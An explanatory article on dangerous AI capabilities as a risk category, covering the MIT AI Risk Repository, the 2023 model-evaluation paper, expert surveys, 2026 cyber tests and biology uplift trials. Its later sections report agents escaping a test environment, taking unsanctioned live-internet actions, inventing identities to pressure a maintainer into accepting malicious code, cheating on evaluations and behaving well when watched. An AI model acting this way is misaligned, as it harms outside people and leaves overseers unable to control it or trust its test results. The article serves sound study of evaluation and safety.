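# Dangerous AI Capabilities as a Risk Category

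## The category in the MIT AI Risk Repository

In research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could contribute to mass harm, whether or not the system ever does it. One example is finding exploitable flaws in a power grid's software. Researchers use the term mostly for general-purpose models, which developers train on very broad data and which can perform many kinds of task, from translation to programming. Because these models are not built for a single job, developers often learn what a model can do only by trying it out.

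Writers on the subject distinguish capability from propensity, which is how inclined a system is to use a capability harmfully. They also distinguish misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, from misalignment, where the system acts against the intentions of its developers or users. The same capability can enable both. Hacking skill helps a criminal who has access to the model, and it could also let a misaligned system escape its developer's computers.

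Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland maintain the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database whose subdomain 7.2 is "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". Its makers started from the problem that people who write about AI risk use one word for different problems and different words for the same problem. For example, "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or a government spying on its citizens. The first version, released in August 2024, contained about 770 risks from 43 published frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The journal version, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), describes a database of 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

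They found 43 of those documents by searching academic databases, following citations and asking experts, sifting through over 17,000 records in the process. They later added 31 more that experts and other readers recommended. They copied each risk in its author's own terms and sorted it in two ways. The Causal Taxonomy records who or what causes the risk (a human, an AI system, or something else), whether it is caused intentionally, and whether it arises before or after the system goes into use. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains, such as misinformation or privacy and security, and 24 subdomains. About 87% of the risks had enough detail for the team to assign them a domain.

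Subdomain 7.2 covers AI systems that develop, gain access to or receive capabilities that increase their potential to cause mass harm. Slattery and colleagues name eight: deception, developing and acquiring weapons, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, cyber-offense (breaking into computer systems), AI development (building or altering other dangerous models), situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether people are monitoring it), and self-proliferation (escaping its confines, finding money and server space, and copying itself). Under their definition, the harm could come from malicious people, misaligned systems, or failure in the system. In a longer description in the supplement, they add long-term strategic planning and suggest that the worst scenarios would involve several capabilities working together. Most of this content comes from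 *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues.

### How the category arose

The team developed its domains using a method called best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers choose the most suitable published taxonomy, sort entries into it, and amend it where they don't fit. The team started with *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Laura Weidinger of DeepMind and colleagues, which has six areas of risk. One of these, malicious uses, already included help with writing code for cyberattacks, but none dealt with the safety of the AI system itself.

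That gap appeared as soon as one author had sorted a first hundred risks, and the team added a seventh domain to fill it. Its first subdomain, 7.1, was "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". For one round, the domain also included lethal autonomous weapons, which are now classified under malicious use. Dangerous capabilities got their own subdomain only in the last round, after the same author had worked through another hundred risks and then the remaining 577. The team concluded that 7.1 mixed the behaviour of misaligned systems with the abilities of systems in general, such as persuading people or obtaining weapons, and moved the abilities into a new subdomain, 7.2.

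The category was created by splitting an existing one to fix a problem in the classification. The split was sensible because it separates AI systems' capabilities from their propensities, but more than half of the database's current entries were added later.

### The borders with 7.1 and 4.2

Subdomain 7.1 is now about conduct. Its definition still refers to misaligned systems "using dangerous capabilities such as manipulation, deception, or situational awareness" to seek power, though, so the vocabulary of 7.2 runs straight through it. On the other side lies subdomain 4.2, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", which covers people using AI to write malware, to develop or improve weapons, or to cause mass harm with them. (Anyone looking it up online should know that the Repository's home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*,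 numbers this subdomain 4.3 and gives 4.2 to fraud.)

A later survey of experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), places a harm in 4.2 if it requires a human to use AI as a weapon, and in 7.2 if it could equally result from misuse, misalignment or accident. It acknowledges that the two categories overlap, and that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

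Suppose a man wants to poison a reservoir and gets a model to correct his chemistry. He is using AI as a tool for a weapon, so the event fits 4.2. But 7.2 covers capabilities like the model's skill at chemistry, and its longer description mentions models that give a human collaborator step-by-step guidance on weapons. In practice, the source's wording determines the subdomain, because Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its author presented it and put it in the single most relevant subdomain. They would probably put "Terrorists may use chatbots to make poisons" in 4.2 and "chatbots may become able to explain how to make poisons" in 7.2, although a regulator worried about one would also be worried about the other.

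Suppose a company uses a model for its accounting and the model, unprompted, lies to the staff about what it has done. This falls under 7.1 because the system is acting against its users. Deception is also listed in 7.2, and the model must have been able to deceive. But it was just as able to the day before, when it reported truthfully, so explaining the lie also requires a propensity to deceive.

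Finally, a model might be able to break into hospital networks but never be asked to and never try. This case involves no misuse, which 4.2 would cover, and no misalignment, which 7.1 would cover, so it fits only under 7.2. It is the best reason for having that category, but also the case in which it is hardest to identify any harm.

### The coded entries

Slattery and colleagues report the following figures for the three subdomains. They call a risk "intentional" if it is an expected outcome of a person or an AI system pursuing a goal.

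| | 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons, mass harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of risks in the database | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Share of documents | 26% | 49% | 60% |
| AI as the cause | 90% | 74% | 14% |
| Humans as the cause | 7% | 8% | 76% |
| Intentional | 70% | 52% | 85% |
| AI as the cause, and intentional | 67% | 51% | 7% |
| Humans as the cause, and intentional | 1% | 1% | 75% |

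Subdomains 7.2 and 4.2 have the same share of entries, but those in 7.2 come from far fewer documents (19, according to the paper's grid). That is around four entries per document, compared with fewer than two for 4.2. Most risk frameworks mention weapons and cyberattacks. A minority discuss capabilities, and those that do tend to list several.

The definition of 7.2 covers malicious people, misaligned systems and system failure, but the entries are spread unevenly across these causes. Two thirds describe an AI system causing harm as an expected result of pursuing a goal. Intentional human action, the nearest match for malicious people, accounts for 1% of entries, and unintended outcomes of an AI system's own actions, the nearest match for failure, account for 8%. Slattery and colleagues interpret the high rate of intentional risks in 7.2, along with similar rates elsewhere, as a sign of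 concern about people purposefully manipulating AI to cause harm. That interpretation fits 4.2 but not 7.2, where nearly all of the intentional risks are attributed to AI systems.

The repository's sorting removes the human cases from 7.2, so the subdomain's figures don't show that the literature sees dangerous capabilities as a problem of rogue AI and hardly ever as one of misuse. Each risk is assigned to only one subdomain, and a risk that involves a malicious person fits naturally in 4.2. Grammar probably plays a part as well. In "the model can acquire weapons", the model is the subject of the sentence, so a coder who follows the author's presentation will record AI as the cause. One hint of this is that 7.2 has the highest share of AI-caused risks of all 24 subdomains, higher even than 7.1, which is about AI systems pursuing goals of their own.

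One reviewer coded each risk, with discussion where it seemed necessary, and Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally studied whether independent users would sort risks the same way. This matters much more for the dangerous capabilities subdomain than for most others, because its borders depend on an author's choice of subject and verb.

### A source of harm among harms

A more basic doubt about 7.2 is that, on a strict view, it is in the wrong taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues say that their Causal Taxonomy deals with what comes before a harm and their Domain Taxonomy with the harm that follows. A capability comes before the harm. Cyber-offense skill, for example, kills people only when somebody or something uses it, such as on a hospital, and other subdomains cover that. The team even excluded documents that discuss sources of risk at a high level of abstraction.

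The strict view would, however, remove much of the taxonomy. Competitive dynamics, governance failure and lack of transparency all have subdomains, but they are sources of harm rather than harms themselves. One expert in the later survey raised this objection about transparency, writing that other risks on the list better captured its bad effects. Elsewhere, the paper describes its subdomains as covering "hazards and harms". A hazard is something that could do damage, like a tank of chlorine. Safety engineers list hazards before anything has leaked, when a list is most useful. The model that could break into hospitals but never does is a hazard in this sense.

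Category 7.2 can therefore stay, provided nobody adds it to the other categories to get a total, which could count the same harm more than once. The causes of a single death from an AI-assisted weapon may appear under 7.2, 4.2 and, if developers had cut corners in a race, competitive dynamics. The 5% figure is a share of entries in documents, so it does not measure how much of the danger from AI lies in capabilities. Slattery and colleagues state that they could not capture likelihood, severity or the interactions between risks.

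### What experts expect from it

Saeri and colleagues, who include several of the Repository's makers, used a Delphi study to estimate the missing severities. In this kind of survey, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, looking five years ahead. They did this once assuming business as usual, with no additional safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

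Under business as usual, dangerous capabilities had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, the same as competitive dynamics and the cyberattacks-and-weapons category. Experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome from dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% on average (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), and at 12% with pragmatic mitigation. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigation scenario short, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind when they lowered their estimates.

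The one-in-five estimate covers any catastrophic outcome, so reporting it as the chance of millions of deaths is a mistake. The survey's scale has ten kinds of harm, and an outcome can count as catastrophic under any of them. It could involve more than a million deaths, $100 billion of financial loss, or a harm not measured in money or deaths, such as a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. An expert who thought a $100 billion wave of cybercrime fairly likely and mass death very unlikely could have answered 20%. Readers cannot tell from the published figure how many experts reasoned that way.

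The interval describes how far the panel's average might have shifted with a somewhat different set of panellists. It does not measure how far the estimate might be from what actually happens. Saeri and colleagues say that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They also list dangerous capabilities among the risks on which experts disagreed more because they had no historical record to start from.

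The problem of overlapping categories also affects these estimates. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from cyberattacks and weapons at 21.0% under business as usual and 12% with mitigation, both almost the same as for dangerous capabilities. It seems more likely that many experts pictured the same events for both categories than that they considered two separate dangers and happened to rate them equally. One expert justified a rating for dangerous capabilities by citing casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which belong in the weapons category under the study's own rule. The study's supplement describes the taxonomy as mutually exclusive by design, while Slattery and colleagues write that its domains are not. Adding the two percentages would be wrong, and Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens.

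Experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, and 120 of the 272 claimed it for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to specialise in a risk may well consider it more serious than their colleagues do. When all the experts could pick three top concerns from the full list, 21.6% picked dangerous capabilities, close to the top but behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

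Participants in forecasting tournaments, who estimate how likely future events are and debate their estimates, have put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 far lower, at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The tournaments used a far stricter threshold for a catastrophe, around 800 million deaths, which must explain much of the gap. It may not explain all of it, since specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a proven record do. Saeri and colleagues reply that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but that standard is loose enough that an estimate of 2.2% for dangerous capabilities would meet it.

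## The 2023 list of dangerous capabilities and the argument behind it

In May 2023, 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), the paper on which most of subdomain 7.2 is based. AI developers were already testing their models for racial and gender bias, toxic language and the recitation of copyrighted text. The paper proposed that they also test for risks of extreme harm, meaning harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or an upheaval such as a war between states.

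The proposal covers only harm from misuse and misalignment. Shevlane and colleagues left out harm from models that do important work badly, because existing tests of accuracy and robustness are the right way to assess it. They also left out risks that depend mostly on how society and the economy react to AI, because testing a model reveals little about them. The Repository's definition of 7.2 is broader because it also includes harm from system failures.

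### Capability and propensity

Shevlane and colleagues want developers to assess how capable a model is of causing extreme harm and how inclined it is to do so. Dangerous-capability evaluations test the first by giving the model a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, and seeing whether it succeeds. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could spread and sustain itself without human help. Google DeepMind was working on a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model has to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. The game is harmless, but winning it takes some of the same skill as manipulating someone.

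Alignment evaluations address propensity. Testers look for signs that a model pursues long-term goals nobody gave it, seeks power, resists being shut down, or colludes with other AI systems against people. They also check whether it resists malicious users' attempts to access its dangerous capabilities.

Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be harder to build than capability evaluations. One success can demonstrate a capability, but to show that a model will behave well, testers need evidence about situations they haven't thought of. A model may say it doesn't object to being switched off, yet try to prevent it when it has a real chance. They suggested testing models in as many settings as possible, including ones that tempt them to misbehave, and examining their internal workings as well as their behaviour.

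They also suggested that developers might need to run both kinds of test before their own staff use a model. OpenAI required an alignment evaluation before internal use of GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models.

### The nine capabilities

| Capability | What a model with this capability can do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and work inside a network without detection |
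| Deception | Make people believe false things, predict how they will react to a lie, and keep the story consistent |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs, even towards false ones, and get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't |
| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use political influence among many competing parties |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help to build new ones, including through scientific discoveries |
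| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many interdependent steps and adapt them when something goes wrong |
| AI development | Build dangerous AI systems, adapt existing ones, or make people who do this much more productive |
| Situational awareness | Tell training, testing and real use apart, and know what it is, who made it and where it runs |
| Self-proliferation | Escape its confines, earn money, buy computing power and run many other AI systems |

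Most of these capabilities are useful for gaining influence or threatening security. Situational awareness is included mainly because it would help a misaligned system evade oversight. Shevlane and colleagues left out general skills such as understanding text and browsing the internet, although nearly any attack would need them. They don't present the list as complete.

The Repository's short definition of 7.2 includes eight of the nine capabilities but omits long-horizon planning. The omission is unfortunate because the riskiest scenarios require a model to combine several capabilities, which would be hard without planning. The model wouldn't need every capability itself, though, because a user could supply what it lacks, or it could pay people or use other AI systems to do part of the work.

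### Where models stand in late 2026

The most striking recent result is in cyber-offense. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A model had first completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

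*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several caveats from AISI. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Unlike most organisations' networks, the test network was small and used no cloud services. It had automated protection but no human defenders, who might well have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours.

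The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed a policy issue by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and said how far they agreed with a position before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a non-political chat, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

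The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching. A propagandist would have no reason to impose those limits, so the practical advantage remains, at least in text.

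An experiment that AISI reported in April 2026 provides evidence on situational awareness. AISI's engineers placed an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to work through a task by itself, in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite their countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent that can work out that it is running at a testing institute has good reason to suspect that it is being tested.

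AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own, which is a rough guide to long-horizon planning in one field. That length has been doubling every few months, and recent models have exceeded the earlier trend.

### The argument in premises

Shevlane and colleagues offer developers a simple heuristic: treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, "assuming misuse and/or misalignment". The reasoning behind it runs roughly as follows:

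1. Training general-purpose models produces capabilities that developers did not seek and often did not foresee.
2. Some combinations of capabilities would be enough for extreme harm if a person, or the model itself, used them for that purpose.
3. Developers cannot rule out in advance that someone will misuse a model or that it will turn out to be misaligned.
4. They should therefore treat a model with such a combination as highly dangerous.

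The argument in effect shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A developer could still release the model, but only with very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment evaluations, that it will behave as intended.

### Whether capabilities arrive abruptly

Some researchers use "emergence" for capabilities that are absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones. Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers test small models first and forecast what a larger one will be able to do, but they acknowledge that emergence makes such forecasts much harder.

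Sceptics reply that the jumps often come from the scoring. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish the task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 61% of the time. The underlying skill has improved gradually, but a test that records only complete successes will show a sudden jump.

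AISI's results show both gradual and abrupt progress. The length of task that models can handle has grown along a fairly regular curve, yet on Zero Energy one model failed every attempt and its successor succeeded in every completed run. This surprised the people whose job was to measure it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reports. The argument requires only that capabilities arrive before people are ready, even if they arrive gradually.

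The claim that nobody sought these capabilities holds up less well today. Developers train models to write and repair software, and finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack. Hacking skill is therefore now a foreseeable by-product of programming skill, but developers still get the dangerous capability along with the useful one.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

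The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more fundamental objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the context of its use. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails people to get them to open a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The model that writes it has no access to what the link leads to, so the only way for it to refuse all phishing requests is to refuse to write emails. Similarly, they argue that a would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask general questions about biology, and that the hard parts of an attack are obtaining materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it.

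They conclude that most defences belong outside the model, in email scanners for example, and that researchers should measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. Similarly, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. They call this "downstream" safety. Work on frontier models is mostly "upstream", because it deals with abilities such as evading human control that aren't tied to any one application.

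Shevlane and colleagues accept part of the objection. They list factors beyond the AI system as a limitation of testing, including the possibility that society is less resilient to powerful AI than people expected. But a general-purpose model has no single context to assess. A car company can restrict its cars to one city, while a company that releases a model to the public can't list everything people will do with it. It can ask whether the model's capabilities would be enough for extreme harm in any setting the model is likely to reach. The answer will change as the world's defences change, so someone has to repeat the assessment.

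The phishing example also supports a narrower claim than the essay's title suggests, which is that developers can't make a model safe just by training it to refuse harmful requests, because many harmful requests look innocent. It doesn't show that a model can't be dangerous, and if anything, it strengthens the premise that developers can't rule out misuse.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, so blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. That seems right, and the two sides are closer than their titles imply. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to provide early warning of what attackers could do with the latest models, such as automating a cyberattack from researching the victim to hiding the traces. This is effectively a dangerous-capability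 evaluation, though they don't call it one. The two sides mainly disagree about how to use the results. Narayanan and Kapoor would use them to strengthen defences elsewhere, while Shevlane and colleagues would also use them to decide whether to train or release the model.

### Assuming the worst without a probability

Critics can also object that the heuristic assumes misuse without addressing how likely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor write that tests can't usefully establish whether a model can be misused, because "the answer is always yes". If so, a developer who assumes misuse learns nothing about the chance of a catastrophe, and might withhold a very useful model to prevent one that would almost never happen. Shevlane and colleagues themselves note that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail.

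One reply is that a rule for handling something dangerous doesn't need an estimate. People who handle guns treat every gun as loaded, whatever proportion of guns are. The heuristic also separates models better than the complaint suggests. Almost any model can help somebody do something bad, but far fewer could help somebody kill tens of thousands of people.

It is also realistic to assume that someone will try to cause mass harm with a widely used model. If only one user in ten million wanted to do so (an illustrative figure), a model with 100 million users would have ten such users. But wanting to cause mass harm is far from succeeding at it, and the complaint is strong on this point. A developer can use the heuristic to identify which models need strong protection, but not to decide how much protection is justified. That depends on how many people would try and how much the model would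 help them.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence

The heuristic also requires developers to know what their models can do, and tests are much better at finding a capability than at ruling one out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as lower bounds on a model's capabilities, because a model that has found a certain kind of security flaw can do at least that much. When a model fails a test, it may lack the capability, or the testers may not have brought it out.

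Poor elicitation has misled researchers before. GPT-3 had existed for many months when researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could significantly improve its performance. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. So GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are evidence of what that model can do with a particular budget and set of tools. Zorz reports that AISI noted that better tools, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve results on the network.

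Shevlane and colleagues also warn that a model with enough situational awareness could recognise that it is being evaluated and deliberately behave well. They give this as one reason to look inside models instead of relying on behaviour alone. Repeated testing could make the problem worse, because developers who keep adjusting their training methods until their models pass may select methods that produce models good at passing evaluations, whether or not those models are safe.

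An agent can pass a test by taking a shortcut, without showing the skill the test was meant to measure, so testers have to read how it reached the answer before they can treat a pass as a lower bound on its ability. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Harm caused by testing

Shevlane and colleagues named several ways evaluations could backfire. Published results and techniques could help attackers, and developers who learn that a rival is ahead might cut corners on safety to catch up. The tests could also harm people directly. They gave a mild example from the Alignment Research Center's test of GPT-4, in which the testers used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. In the extreme case, a badly managed test of self-proliferation could end in actual proliferation.

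An incident closer to the extreme case occurred in July 2026, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, describes a model that found previously unknown vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into an outside organisation's live network. OpenAI later said that Astra, which it had not yet released, "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face".

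AISI had an incident of its own in the same month, which it disclosed in August. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff were comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

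AISI wanted to measure the most these agents could do, so it had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Unlike the model in the Hugging Face incident, they hadn't escaped, and they had no instructions for or against deceiving anyone. In some runs, AISI had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed. That error can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes went beyond the scope even when they had everything they needed.

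The test was designed to measure capability but also produced evidence about propensity. It is hard to say how strong that evidence is, because the actions came from a small number of runs under unusual conditions, and most came from a single sustained effort by one agent. AISI also couldn't establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. If an agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, its conduct is weaker evidence of what it would knowingly do to a person, although the maintainer would have been just as badly off.

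AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and made three changes, described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. By the start of October it was able to resume most of its testing. The tighter controls may make failures harder to interpret. AISI had allowed internet access to match what a human attacker would have, and a model that fails without it may only lack tools. Simulations are one way to study unsanctioned attacks without exposing outsiders to them. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks on software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

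## How much a model adds to what people can already do

How much protection a model needs depends partly on how much it would help people who want to misuse it. Researchers call this help uplift, and define it as how well people do a task with the AI system minus how well they do it with what they already have, usually the internet. For example, a model that can recite a textbook on poisons gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Marginal risk is the difference in harm between the same two cases.

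Uplift on a task doesn't translate directly into risk. Suppose an attacker must succeed at all four steps of an attack, and success at one step doesn't affect the chances at the others.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1% |
| AI helps with steps 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.2% |
| AI helps with steps 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |

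Help with the first two steps more than triples the attacker's chance of success, but the increase is only about two percentage points, and the attacker still fails 97 times out of 100. Even perfect help with those steps would raise the chance to only 4%, because the attacker would still have to complete the other steps unaided. Researchers who test only the easier part of an attack can therefore find a large uplift without learning much about whether the whole attack would work.

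Most of the published trials concern biology. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), is that a virus can spread far beyond its first victims. Every safety framework that frontier developers had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk.

### Two studies from January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest) describes an exercise at the American research institute RAND in which researchers played the attackers. Twelve teams of three each wrote an attack plan for one of four fictional groups, such as a doomsday cult. They had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Four teams used only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models that were available in the summer of 2023.

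Eight specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged the biology and four judged the operation. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, which penalises a plan that is weak in either area. Teams with a language model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance about two times in three if the models made no difference. The specialists rated none of the plans satisfactory.

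Results from three extra teams, all with access to a model, suggest that a team's members mattered more than its tools. Two teams with little knowledge of biology or language models came last and third from last among the 15. A team skilled at getting round models' safeguards got the highest score, 5.24, but judging by its chat logs, it owed this mostly to diligent reading of published research. Its score is also inflated relative to the others, because its plan did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

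In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI tested more people on shorter tasks. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. The biologists used a version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version, which refused a request in roughly one conversation in ten.

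GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI used one-sided t-tests to check whether the gains were larger than chance would readily produce, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

OpenAI's use of the Bonferroni correction drew an objection. A researcher who makes 20 comparisons and accepts any result that luck alone would produce less than 5% of the time should expect about one false alarm. The correction divides that threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would have to get below 0.25%. OpenAI compared five measures across five tasks and two groups, and acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

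The correction sensibly guards against picking the best of many results after the fact. But it also makes real effects easier to miss, and OpenAI noted that missing a danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm. Naming total accuracy as the main measure in advance would have avoided most of the problem.

The RAND exercise was too small to provide much evidence on whether language models help. A rough calculation from its published figures puts the 95% interval for the effect of using a model between about 1.2 points worse and 0.8 points better. One of the two models also refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web, so the results partly reflect that model's safeguards.

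Neither study involved laboratory work, so neither could show whether anyone would have succeeded in making a weapon. Both also used models that are very weak compared with current ones. They are decent evidence that the chatbots of 2023 gave people planning an attack little help beyond what the internet already provided, but poor evidence about later models.

### Larger gains on written tasks

Anthropic repeated the basic RAND design in 2025 with its own models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

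Anthropic reports that this time, people using its Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. It describes the result as an important update to RAND's. The groups were so small that a few unusually able people could have shifted an average. Still, Anthropic has little commercial reason to exaggerate how much its models help would-be bioterrorists, and the result contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4.

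Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. With access to several language models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts who had used only the internet, and the novices with AI beat those experts on three.

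The comparison with experts gave the novices an advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people weren't making full use of the models. Nearly 90% of participants said that safeguards had caused them little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

Later models have continued the trend. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that people using the model in a virology trial made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Opus 4.6.

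### A trial in the laboratory

Laboratory trials are rarer because they are slow and expensive. Anthropic ran one in 2024 with eight people and saw no uplift, although everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet to help them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another small pilot, with staff from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States.

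Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly split 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet with all AI tools blocked, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology turned off.

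Participants spent four hours a day for eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working on five tasks that together model a procedure with dangerous uses. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours, in using language models. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

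Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had chosen this as their main outcome in advance, and it showed no sign of uplift (p = 0.759).

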